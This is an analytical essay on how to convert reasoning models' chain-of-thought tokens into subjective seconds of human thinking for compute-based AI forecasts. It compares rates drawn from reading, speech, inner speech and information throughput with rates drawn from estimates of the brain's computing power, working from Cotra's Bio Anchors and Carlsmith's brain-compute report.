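# Converting Reasoning Models' Chains of Thought into Subjective Seconds of Human Thinking

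## Subjective seconds in compute-based AI forecasts

A subjective second is the time an AI model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this unit to forecast when developers might be able to afford the computation for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most people call her draft report "Bio Anchors" because it takes its main quantities from biology, especially the computing power of the human brain.

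For a language model, the data in that definition is text, which the model reads and writes as tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce one token, a computer normally runs the whole network once, which is called a forward pass. A forward pass consists of multiplications and additions on the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. Some designs leave most of their parameters idle at each step, so only the active parameters, the ones used for a given token, count. Each active parameter requires about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2e11 (200 billion) FLOP per token.

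The language models of 2020 mostly answered immediately. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can run to thousands of tokens. The training is mostly reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters based on scores for its attempts at problems. A forecaster who wants to keep using Cotra's subjective seconds has to decide how many chain-of-thought tokens equal one second of human thinking, a choice Cotra did not have to make.

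### One unit for running a model and for training it

Cotra illustrates the idea with a person who reads three or four words per second, in a passage that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, quotes in its summary of her draft. One subjective second for a language model is then the time it takes to process three or four words. If a model runs on 1,000 times the FLOP/s of a human brain and processes 3,000 to 4,000 words per second, it performs about as many FLOP per subjective second as the person does per second.

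The comparison doesn't depend on clock speed, which is useful because developers largely choose it. Cotra (2020) points out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that researchers can often set how many forward passes they run per second, whereas the network itself determines the FLOP per pass. She expected the longest training runs in her forecast to need thousands of passes per second, since they would take far too long at human speed.

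The same unit measures how much experience a model gets in training. By Cotra's count, DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, played for 400,000 subjective years, and OpenAI's Dota program played for 7,000. GPT-3, the largest language model of the day, read 300 billion tokens, which she converts into roughly 3,000 subjective years of reading at a human pace, or 100 lifetimes of about 32 years. A forecaster can then multiply the length of training in subjective seconds by the FLOP the model performs in each one.

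### The training formula

Cotra writes the computation for a training run as a product:

**Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. Cotra's central value for a transformative model is about 1e16. She started from 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain, an estimate from a separate study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, and raised it tenfold. In Filan's interview with her, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained the increase as the net of two adjustments. A transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which might reduce the compute it needs by a factor of ten. But the things people design tend to be roughly a hundred times worse than what evolution has produced. For example, she said that an eye has more megapixels than a camera, takes up less room and costs less to make.

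P is the number of parameters, about 3e14, which Cotra derived by dividing F by about 30. Cotra settled on that divisor by assuming that a transformative model would have roughly the same ratio of computation to parameters as existing networks, and by allowing for between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second. Any change to the brain estimate therefore enters the formula twice, through F and through P. If F increases tenfold, training compute increases by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude.

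A model with P parameters needs K × P^α data points. K is a constant, about 1,700 in her worked example. The exponent α is about 0.8, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the number of data points needed by about 1.7. For P = 3e14, the model needs about 6.5e14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.

The remaining term, H, is the effective horizon length. It is the amount of data, in subjective seconds, that a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. H is in effect the length of one data point, so multiplying FLOP per subjective second by subjective seconds per data point and by the number of data points gives a total in FLOP.

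With a horizon H of one second, training takes 1e16 × 1 × 6.5e14, or about 6.5e30 FLOP. With H at one year, about 3.2e7 seconds, it takes about 2e38 FLOP. The model size and the number of data points are the same in both cases. Cotra's median ranges from roughly 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP depending on the horizon, and these two results are near the ends of that range. For comparison, GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The retrospective also judges that the central date of Cotra's forecast, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible.

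Cotra also tried the formula on a humbler problem, a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed one subjective hour for H, since people need hours of play to get good at a new game, and a network somewhere between a bee and a mouse, with F at 1e11 and P at 3e9. The answer was 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at her price for computing, and she thought it unsurprising that nobody had spent that on so small a prize. (The line as printed raises 1e11 to the power 0.8, which would give about 4e26. Her total is right for the 3e9 parameters she had named just before.)

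### What counts as a data point

H accounts for almost all of the difference between 1e31 and 1e38, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. In the interview with Filan, she gave examples in which feedback takes progressively longer to arrive. A language model predicts the next word and immediately gets feedback on whether it was right, which counts as one data point. A StarCraft program plays for ten minutes before it gets feedback on whether it won. A student works on a hard problem for an hour before checking the answer in the back of the book. At the extreme, an animal lives for years before it either reproduces or does not.

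*Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's plain-language account of the method, explains the same idea in terms of the cost of a "try". A million tries at an hour-long task cost far more than a million tries at a one-second task. Karnofsky adds that many long tasks break into short ones, which makes H hard to pin down. A model that has had a million tries at writing the next sentence of an essay may be able to write a whole essay without ever having been trained on whole essays.

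So the effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but by Cotra's account OpenAI's program learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. She expected the same of a model that handles customer-service calls. Such a model mostly has to learn to produce sensible English, where feedback comes almost token by token, and little of what it learns depends on how the call ends.

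No one knows how far such mixtures lower H, and the answer is sensitive to the assumed mix. In one of her calculations, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on in factors of ten up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2.

Cotra argued for long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Standard training algorithms were, in her view, far less efficient than that, so developers would need to train for the ability to learn. Evolution had selected animals for that ability over generations that lasted months or years, and she took this as a first guess at how long it takes to tell a slightly better learner from a slightly worse one. She also described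 several ways researchers might manage with shorter horizons. Human judges could reward behaviour that tends to bring later benefits, as parents do with homework. Skills learned on short problems might carry over to long ones. Developers might also train a model on the short steps of explicit verbal reasoning and then chain many of them together, which resembles a chain of thought.

She did not choose between these arguments. She split the possible horizons into three classes, each covering a factor of 1,000, and weighted them.

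| Class | Range of H | Median H | Median training FLOP, as Cotra states it | Formula at the median H, with her central values | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 | 2e32 | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3e34 | 2e35 | 30% |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 | 2e38 | 15% |

She gave the medium class the most weight because she found it easy to believe that the shortcuts would cut a horizon of months by a factor of 100 or 1,000, but harder to believe they would cut it by a further factor of 1,000. She split the remaining 35% between three other biological comparisons (25% in total) and the chance that the computation estimates in all her hypotheses were too low (10%).

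The sources contain some discrepancies. Cotra's text starts the long class at 8.8 hours, evidently a slip for 1.7 weeks, since she says the classes are equally wide and puts the long median at one year. Epoch AI swaps the short and long weights, as does CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook appendix that draws on Epoch AI's summary. The table's two FLOP columns also differ, by a factor of 20 at the short end. This is probably partly because Cotra combined whole probability distributions, while the formula column multiplies single central values. But Epoch AI gives her medians as 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37, so some of the gap may come from loose rounding or a change between drafts. When she posted the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra described its particular numbers as very much in flux. They are accurate to about an order of magnitude, but this imprecision is small compared with the effect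 of H, which alone changes the answer by seven orders of magnitude.

### Tokens per subjective second

H has an oddity in its definition. It is an amount of data, but Cotra states it in seconds, and the only way from one to the other is to know how much data a person gets through in a second. F has the same dependence. For any language model that exists, an outsider who knows the active parameters can work out the FLOP per token, and F follows from an identity:

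**F = FLOP per token × tokens per subjective second**

Cotra could leave the second factor, tokens per subjective second, vague because she based F on the brain, for a model nobody had built, rather than calculating it from tokens. Her conversion of GPT-3's 300 billion tokens into 100 billion subjective seconds implies 3 tokens per subjective second. Her central transformative model has 3e14 parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, it would use 6e14 FLOP per token and would have to produce about 17 tokens per subjective second to reach 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. The two figures need not conflict, because she allowed for designs that use up to 100 FLOP per parameter in a pass, but she meant neither as a measurement.

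The rate makes no difference when a forecaster already knows how many tokens one data point contains. Multiplying that number by the FLOP per token gives F × H directly, and the subjective second cancels. Cotra's long horizons, however, start from the generation times of animals, which are lengths of ordinary time. To work out how much compute a particular language model needs for a year of experience, a forecaster has to specify how many tokens make up a second of it.

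The same goes for a newer measure that also starts from human time, a model's task-completion time horizon. This is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), the figure is the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at that success rate, not how long the AI can work independently.

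METR, the research organisation behind the measure, lists Cotra's draft among earlier explorations of the idea, but the two horizons are easy to confuse. Cotra's horizon, H, is a property of a training problem and determines how much compute each data point takes, while METR's describes what a finished model can do. If skills learned on short problems carry over to long ones, a model trained with an H of minutes could have a METR horizon of many hours. METR's measure also provides a human time for each task, which one can compare with the number of tokens a model spent on it.

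Suppose a person takes ten seconds to work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill, and a reasoning model with 100 billion active parameters writes 2,000 tokens to reach the same answer. At the reading-speed figure of 3 tokens per subjective second, those tokens equal about 11 subjective minutes, and F is 6e11. If the person's ten seconds set the rate instead, a subjective second holds 200 tokens and F is 4e13. An hour of human work then takes the model 720,000 tokens instead of about 11,000, and a year-long training horizon needs 67 times as much compute. Which tokens-per-second figure belongs in the identity when a model reasons in writing?

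## Conversions from human reading, speaking and typing speed

Reading, speaking and typing speeds are easy to measure, so the simplest way to set the number of tokens in a subjective second is to assume that a model processes text at the speed a person does, which gives a language rate. For example, someone who speaks 150 words per minute says 2.5 words per second, or about 3.3 tokens per second at three quarters of a word per token.

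### The rates behind the 2020 forecast

Cotra based her range of 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second on what a model would need to work at human speed. Carlsmith estimated that each synapse (a connection between two neurons) fires about 0.1 to 2 times per second, so she reasoned that a model whose parameters correspond to synapses should use each parameter about that often. She also noted that people speak about 2.5 words per second in conversation and read about 4, and that good typists type slightly more than 1, so a model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes per second. She used reaction times too. People take about 250 milliseconds to react, or closer to 100 if they are fighter pilots or competitive video game players, so a model that performs one action per pass would need 4 to 10 passes per second to match them.

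A factor of 100 between the ends of the range was tolerable for estimating the model's parameter count. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass, so her model could perform from 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, that allows 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Her central value of 3e14 is somewhat below the middle of that range because she expected researchers to favour designs with fewer parameters, which need less training data. An existing language model has a fixed size, so F varies by the same factor of 100. With 100 billion active parameters, F is 2e10 at the bottom of her range and 2e12 at the top.

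Her 3,000 subjective years of reading for GPT-3 give a narrower figure, 3.2 tokens per second before rounding, which is slower than her own reading speed. At 4 words per second, or 5.3 tokens per second, GPT-3's training text would take about 1,800 years to read. She may have counted one word as one token, in which case it would take 3,200 years at 3 words per second and 2,400 years at 4. The discrepancy is less than a factor of two, too little to matter in her forecast.

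Her assumption that the imaginary reader never stops to sleep or eat matters more for the training horizon. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need 9,000 calendar years. A subjective year is therefore a year of continuous processing, or about 100 million tokens at 3.2 tokens per second. The animal generation times behind Cotra's long horizons, by contrast, include time spent asleep.

prerat's blog post *The Window is One Work Week* applies much the same rate to current coding agents, which are models that work through a programming task in many steps. prerat takes 150 spoken words per minute as the human "speed of thought" and counts one word as one token, which gives 2.5 tokens per second. An agent's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, holds about 200,000 usable tokens. A person would need about 22 hours to think through that many tokens, which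 is roughly a working week for someone who manages five hours of focused thinking a day. Counting each token as three quarters of a word would reduce this to 17 hours. A model that generates 50 tokens per second fills the window in a little over an hour, so it runs at 20 times human speed. prerat gives a speed-up of 150 times for a service that generates 750 tokens per second, but the same arithmetic gives 300.

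prerat's reason for using speaking speed is that a person's internal monologue might run at about that pace. Cotra did not need this assumption, because she was asking how fast a model must work to keep up with people. Suppose a model holds a conversation at a normal 3.3 tokens per second and writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token it speaks. It then needs about 37 passes per second, almost four times the top of Cotra's range, although the person on the other end of the line notices nothing unusual about its pace. Counting all 37 at the language rate means treating each second of that conversation as 11 seconds of human thinking. This makes sense only if people think at about the speed at which they talk.

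### Ten bits per second

Some evidence suggests that they do. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviewed measurements of human performance from most of a century and concluded that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister illustrate the rate with the game Twenty Questions. Twenty well-chosen questions can single out one of about a million things, so the player's choice carries about 20 bits. The player takes a few seconds to think of it, which gives a rate of 10 bits per second or less.

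Their general method is to work out how many distinct actions a person could have performed in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. For example, an advanced typist copies 120 words per minute, or 2 words per second. A word has about five characters, and each character carries only about 1 bit because English is so predictable, so the typist handles 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count. When expert typists have to copy random characters their speed drops sharply, which suggests that the bottleneck is the amount of new information and not the speed of their fingers. (Few people type this fast. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish analysis of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words per minute.)

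On the same assumptions a word carries 5 bits and a token 3.75, so 10 bits per second is 2.7 tokens per second. In the typist's case this conversion is circular, since it only recovers the typing speed it started from. The tasks without language are a better test:

- The American speedcuber Tommy Cherry inspected a Rubik's Cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, the equivalent of 3.1 tokens per second.
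- A memory champion studied binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them, which is 4.9 bits or 1.3 tokens per second.
- Another champion memorised the order of a deck of cards in 12.74 seconds. That is 17.7 bits or 4.7 tokens per second.

All three results fall between the speeds of typing and reading, and these are record holders.

The conversion from bits to tokens is less reliable than it looks from these figures. Zheng and Meister's table also lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech, the latter from a comparison of 17 languages. At 3.75 bits per token, 39 bits per second would mean speaking more than 450 words per minute. Nobody converses that fast, so the comparison must have used a figure far higher than 5 bits per word. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was in recorded conversations. It reports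 an average of 13 bits per second for conversational English, a third of the 17-language figure, and notes that a better predictor would lower it further. The number of bits in a stretch of speech therefore depends on who or what is predicting it, and this alone can change the token rate by a factor of three.

Chains of thought may also carry less information per token than ordinary English. In the recorded conversations, more than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit each. If a model restated the question and rechecked its sums so often that its tokens averaged half a bit, 10 bits per second would correspond to 20 tokens per second.

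Outside neuroscientists have mostly accepted the 10-bit figure for deliberate thought. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who is named in the paper's acknowledgements, described the limit as roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation.

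Even if the figure is right, it does not measure how much thinking goes into an answer. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, describes the quantity as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can eliminate per second. If a chess player thinks for ten minutes and then chooses one of 30 legal moves, the choice carries about 5 bits, or half a second's worth of behaviour at 10 bits per second. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before picking the same move also produces about 5 bits. Because the two totals are the same, they don't show how many of the model's tokens correspond to one second of the player's thinking.

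Zheng and Meister argue that a person's thoughts during those ten minutes come one at a time. In their view, people feel that their inner life is much richer than anything they can express because they could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and they mistake this for being able to have them all at once. Even chess grandmasters consider their candidate moves one after another. If they are right, a single written chain at least has the same form as human deliberation. A person might still get through each step much faster than anyone could say it.

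### The speed of inner speech

Inner speech is the silent talking that many people notice when they think. To time it, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, asked 20 adults to produce the first sentence that came to mind, sometimes aloud and sometimes silently, and to time themselves. The silent sentences were slightly but significantly faster, possibly because moving the tongue and lips takes extra time. Netsell and colleagues caution that self-timing needs checking against physical measures, but the result supports a rate close to speaking speed for people who think in full sentences.

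In *The Rate of Inner Speech* (Korba, 1990), participants silently solved verbal problems while electrodes recorded the activity of their speech muscles. Afterwards they reported the fragmentary inner speech they had used, then expanded it into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. Their inner speech ran at more than 4,000 words per minute, counted in the words of the full statements. That is 67 words or 89 tokens per second, about 27 times the speed of conversation.

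The participants had only the fragments and supplied the rest later, so none of them silently pronounced 67 words in a second. If Korba had asked for more thorough explanations, the word counts and the rate would have gone up, even though the participants' thinking would have been the same. Researchers disagree about whether this sort of compression can be studied. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* describes a model in which inner speech ranges from full sentences to "thinking in pure meaning", but also cites researchers who drop that dimension because they consider it impossible to manipulate or measure. *Inner Speech*, a review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), calls the field's methods diffuse and notes that inner speech varies from person to person.

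The expansion makes Korba's experiment interesting to a forecaster, though, because a reasoning model often writes out steps that a person would skip or take in at a glance. A forecaster wants to know how much text it takes to spell out one second of human thought, which is closer to what Korba counted than to what Netsell and colleagues timed. But the figure of 89 tokens per second comes from a single experiment that relied on people's own accounts of their thinking, so it is better treated as a sign that the rate could be well above speaking speed than as a value to put into a formula.

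The table applies the candidate rates to a model with 100 billion active parameters and to a chain of thought of 2,000 tokens.

| Basis | Speed | Tokens per subjective second | F (FLOP per subjective second) | Human time for 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average typing | 51 words per minute | 1.1 | 2.3e11 | 29 minutes |
| Expert typing, or 10 bits per second (Zheng and Meister) | 120 words per minute | 2.7 | 5.3e11 | 12.5 minutes |
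| GPT-3's reading years (Cotra) | 300 billion tokens in 3,000 years | 3.2 | 6.3e11 | 10.5 minutes |
| Conversation | 2.5 words per second | 3.3 | 6.7e11 | 10 minutes |
| Reading | 4 words per second | 5.3 | 1.1e12 | 6 minutes |
| Fastest reactions, one token each | 100 milliseconds | 10 | 2e12 | 3 minutes |
| Expanded inner speech (Korba) | 4,000 words per minute | 89 | 1.8e13 | 22 seconds |

Ordinary reading, speaking and typing speeds differ by a factor of about five. Korba's figure is 17 times the fastest of them, but far below the rates derived from comparing a model's computation with the brain's. A training horizon of one year equals 100 million tokens at Cotra's reading rate and 2.8 billion at Korba's rate.

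### Intake and output

A more basic objection to all these conversions is that a person may not have a single rate of processing data. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, that the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million, and that the person's behaviour reflects about 10 bits per second. At 3.75 bits per token, these rates are 430 million, 27 million and 2.7 tokens per second. Each is in some sense the amount of data a human processes in one second. A forecaster who uses the last figure counts only information that affects behaviour, which may be sensible but is not a choice that measurements can settle.

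Reading speed gives a good conversion for a model learning from existing text. A person and a model can read the same book, and the person's reading time is easy to measure. The text serves as the common amount of data, so nobody has to decide how many bits reach the retina. Cotra's conversion for GPT-3 works this way, and it suits any other model's training on human-written text about equally well.

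The answer doesn't carry over to a chain of thought. Reading speed measures how fast a person takes in text, but a model both writes its chain of thought and takes it in, since each token becomes part of the input for the next. A person who solves the same problem never sees that text. Timing someone reading the chain measures how long it takes to follow the model's working, which can be much longer than solving the problem. In the earlier restaurant bill example, a person would take six minutes to read the model's 2,000 tokens, but ten seconds to work out the answer. Speaking and typing are closer to what the model does, because they produce text, but they would take even longer, at 10 and 29 minutes. The numbers in the example are invented, so they aren't evidence about real models, but they show that the language rate overstates the human time when a model writes down much more than a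 person would need to think.

Reading speed is still a reasonable measure for the questions, documents and code that a reasoning model takes in. prerat also treats the subjective speed of input as a separate matter. Input and reasoning can have different rates even though a model uses roughly the same number of FLOP to read a token as to write one. Suppose a model reads a contract of 16,000 tokens and then writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about one clause. A person would need 50 minutes to read the contract at 4 words per second. The reasoning adds 10 minutes at speaking speed or 22 seconds at Korba's rate, so the choice of rate only changes the total from 60 minutes to about 50. If the model instead gets a one-line question and writes 16,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is 80 minutes at speaking speed and 3 minutes at Korba's rate.

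## Conversions from the brain's computing power

A forecaster can sidestep reading and inner speech by counting arithmetic. The compute rate is the number of tokens a model could produce with one second's worth of brain computation:

**Compute rate = brain FLOP/s ÷ (2 × active parameters)**

For short texts, the denominator is accurate to within a small factor, but the numerator is a guess about neuroscience, and reasonable guesses differ by a factor of 10,000.

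### Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s

Cotra took her figure of 1e15 FLOP/s from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a person can, given the right software, which is a different question from how many FLOP/s the brain performs. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he compares the problem to building a brick bridge with only one existing bridge as a guide. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, it has no obvious equivalent in bricks.

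Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that adds up the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Each neuron sends out an electrical pulse, or spike, about 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron needs about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complex, which gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for modelling whether it fires, which gives the same range across 1e11 neurons.

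Brains also learn while they work, and neuroscientists don't agree on how. Most of the learning rules they have proposed take little computation. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, takes about twice as much computation as running the same network without training it. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were sympathetic to a budget of 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike. A reasoning model's parameters stay fixed while it writes, so a strict comparison would leave out the brain's learning. This would probably change the estimate by much less than its overall uncertainty.

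His other methods are rougher checks. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 1e9 FLOP per image, or 1e10 FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that matching a person would take 100 times more computation, and that the brain devotes 0.01% to 0.1% of its capacity to this kind of recognition. That puts the whole brain at 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, but he describes both assumptions as "very made-up". Scaling up from the retina gives 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s, depending on how much computation one attributes to the retina. Comparing how much data moves around a brain and a V100 graphics chip suggests 1e14 FLOP/s or less, while a similar comparison with supercomputers suggests 1e16 to 3e17. Finally, physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the brain's roughly 20 watts could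 perform at most about 7e21 ordinary FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. 1e15 is the middle of his range of 1e13 to 1e17 on a logarithmic scale. It is also his median for the only type of brain model he was willing to assign probabilities to.

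The figure has remained the usual central estimate partly because later forecasters start from it instead of making their own. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s to 1e24 FLOP per year, or about 3e16 FLOP/s, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. Like Cotra's tenfold increase, this increase adjusts for the computers and software that people build and leaves the estimate for the brain itself unchanged.

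### Criticism and later estimates

Some critics put the number much higher. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reads Carlsmith's four methods as converging on 1e15 to 1e21 FLOP/s, which would place the usual figure at the bottom of the range. But that range omits the lower half of the one Carlsmith favoured. The figures near 1e21 come from the energy limit, which is an upper bound, and from a neural network that researchers trained to imitate a single neuron in fine detail. Running one such network for each of the brain's neurons would take about 1e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave this result little weight because a smaller network might be enough.

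*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates the brain's computing power at 8.6e16 to 1.7e18 FLOP/s. It assumes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per neuron per cycle and 1,000 to 2,000 cycles per second, the maximum rate that a neuron's recovery time after each spike allows. Real neurons fire far less often. At one cycle per second, the top of Carlsmith's range for average firing, the same formula would give about 9e13 to 9e14 FLOP/s. The paper's estimate therefore describes a brain in which every neuron fires at its maximum rate, so it is not much use for converting a second of ordinary thinking.

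A more basic problem is that nobody has settled which brain processes to count. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 1e16 FLOP/s, from a range of 1e15 to 1e17, and says it gives a range because the question "has no canonical answer". Including the processing in a neuron's branches before it fires, and then the slower chemical signals, raises the estimate by orders of magnitude. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, also consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful copy of a brain would need.

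Carlsmith found the arguments for numbers below his range more convincing than those for numbers above it. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a model might not need to represent each one. His method also substantially overestimates the capacity of ordinary computers when applied to their transistors. In an appendix, he asks how many FLOP/s it would take to play the video game Donkey Kong the way an old processor, the MOS 6502, plays it. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, but the answer still depends on whether one has to imitate its transistors, its logic gates or only its larger parts. Nothing published since 2020 has removed this ambiguity or narrowed the range much.

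### From FLOP/s to tokens

For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the central estimate gives 1e15 ÷ 2e11, or 5,000 tokens per subjective second. The table repeats the calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) described it as the most capable open model on Epoch's index. It uses 32 billion of its roughly 1 trillion parameters for each token, so the simple count is 6.4e10 FLOP per token.

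| Basis for the brain estimate | FLOP/s | Tokens per subjective second, 100 billion active parameters | Tokens per subjective second, Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 1e13 | 50 | 160 |
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 1e15 | 5,000 | 15,600 |
| Cotra's transformative model; *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 1e16 | 50,000 | 156,000 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 1e17 | 500,000 | 1.6 million |
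| Detailed single-neuron model, scaled up | 1e21 | 5 billion | 16 billion |

The compute rate is as low as the language rates only at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, where it is 50 tokens per second, compared with 89 from Korba's experiment on inner speech. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the compute rate is more than 50 times Korba's figure.

This conversion makes F equal to the brain's FLOP/s for every model, because a smaller model gets proportionally more tokens per subjective second. A subjective hour always takes 3.6e18 FLOP at the central estimate. In that time, the model with 100 billion active parameters would write 18 million tokens and Kimi K2.6 about 56 million. Oddly, this means that if a developer compresses a model to a tenth of its size without changing its output, the human time corresponding to that output also falls to a tenth.

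The compute rate gives much shorter estimates of a model's experience during training than the reading rate does. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the estimate falls from 3,000 subjective years of reading to a little over three years of brain computation. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a data point one subjective year long would contain about 160 billion tokens at the compute rate, compared with 100 million at the reading rate.

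### Why the answers differ by a factor of 1,600

Suppose this model writes a chain of thought of 20,000 tokens. At 2e11 FLOP per token, it performs 4e15 FLOP, which is equivalent to 4 seconds of a brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s. A person reading 3.2 tokens per second would need about 1 hour 44 minutes to read it. The two conversions differ by a factor of about 1,600 for a chain of any length, because one second corresponds to 5,000 tokens in the first and 3.2 in the second.

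Even at a low estimate of the brain's computing power, the chain converts to much less time than it takes to read. At 1e13 FLOP/s, it is equivalent to less than 7 minutes of brain activity, a sixteenth of the reading time. At 1e17 FLOP/s, it is equivalent to a twenty-fifth of a second.

The gap comes from the size of the network. If a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s handled 3.2 tokens per second, it would use about 3e14 FLOP per token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, that is a network with 1.6e14 active parameters, about as many as a brain has synapses and 1,600 times as many as the model in the example. Cotra's transformative model was a network of this kind, running a few forward passes per second. The brain in Carlsmith's estimate is also a huge network that uses each connection about once per second or less. A reasoning model makes many passes through a much smaller network. The model in the example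 would have to use each active parameter 5,000 times per second to match the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s.

The choice between 4 seconds and 104 minutes depends partly on whether many small passes can replace a few enormous ones. The compute rate is about right if a pass's usefulness is proportional to its FLOP. The language rate is closer if a written token is roughly as useful as a word of inner speech, even when a small network produces it. Neither assumption follows from the definition of a subjective second.

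The 4-second figure also assumes that the person's entire brain works on the problem, but someone doing algebra also uses their brain to see the page and sit upright. By Carlsmith's estimate, the visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If only a tenth of the brain's computation went into the algebra, the same chain would be equivalent to 40 seconds of doing algebra. That would reduce the gap to a factor of about 160, but researchers don't know how to measure what share of the brain's computation goes into a task.

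### Attention, memory traffic and idle chips

Two FLOP per active parameter is not the full cost of a token. A language model also performs attention, the operation by which each new token draws on the earlier ones. Its cost grows with the context length, the number of tokens the model has to take into account. Epoch AI uses this formula:

**Attention FLOP per token = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers**

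Layers are the network's successive stages, and heads are parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer. For each earlier token, a head compares a list of d_k numbers with the new token and then combines a second list, of d_v numbers, into the result.

For Kimi K2.6, attention adds substantially to the computation even at moderate lengths. Epoch AI modelled K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which can perform 7.2e17 FLOP/s on four-bit numbers. After a prompt of 8,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 0.3 milliseconds of the rack's computing time. The 2 FLOP per active parameter account for only 0.09 milliseconds of this, and attention takes the rest. Attention uses eight-bit numbers. If the chips process these half as fast as four-bit numbers, attention takes about 7.5e10 FLOP per token, slightly more than the 6.4e10 for the active parameters.

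With a context of 128,000 tokens, attention would take about 1.1e12 FLOP per token, and Kimi K2.6's compute rate at the central brain estimate would drop from 15,600 tokens per second to about 800. The 20,000-token chain is less affected because its context averages only about 10,000 tokens if the prompt is short. Its human equivalent for Kimi K2.6 rises from 1.3 seconds to about 3 seconds, which is still less than a thousandth of the reading time.

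Some of this arithmetic only serves to reduce memory traffic, so counting it as extra thinking would be a mistake. For example, Kimi K2.6 stores its data on earlier tokens in compressed form and works on it without unpacking it, which takes roughly four times as many attention FLOP as a similar model with ordinary attention would use.

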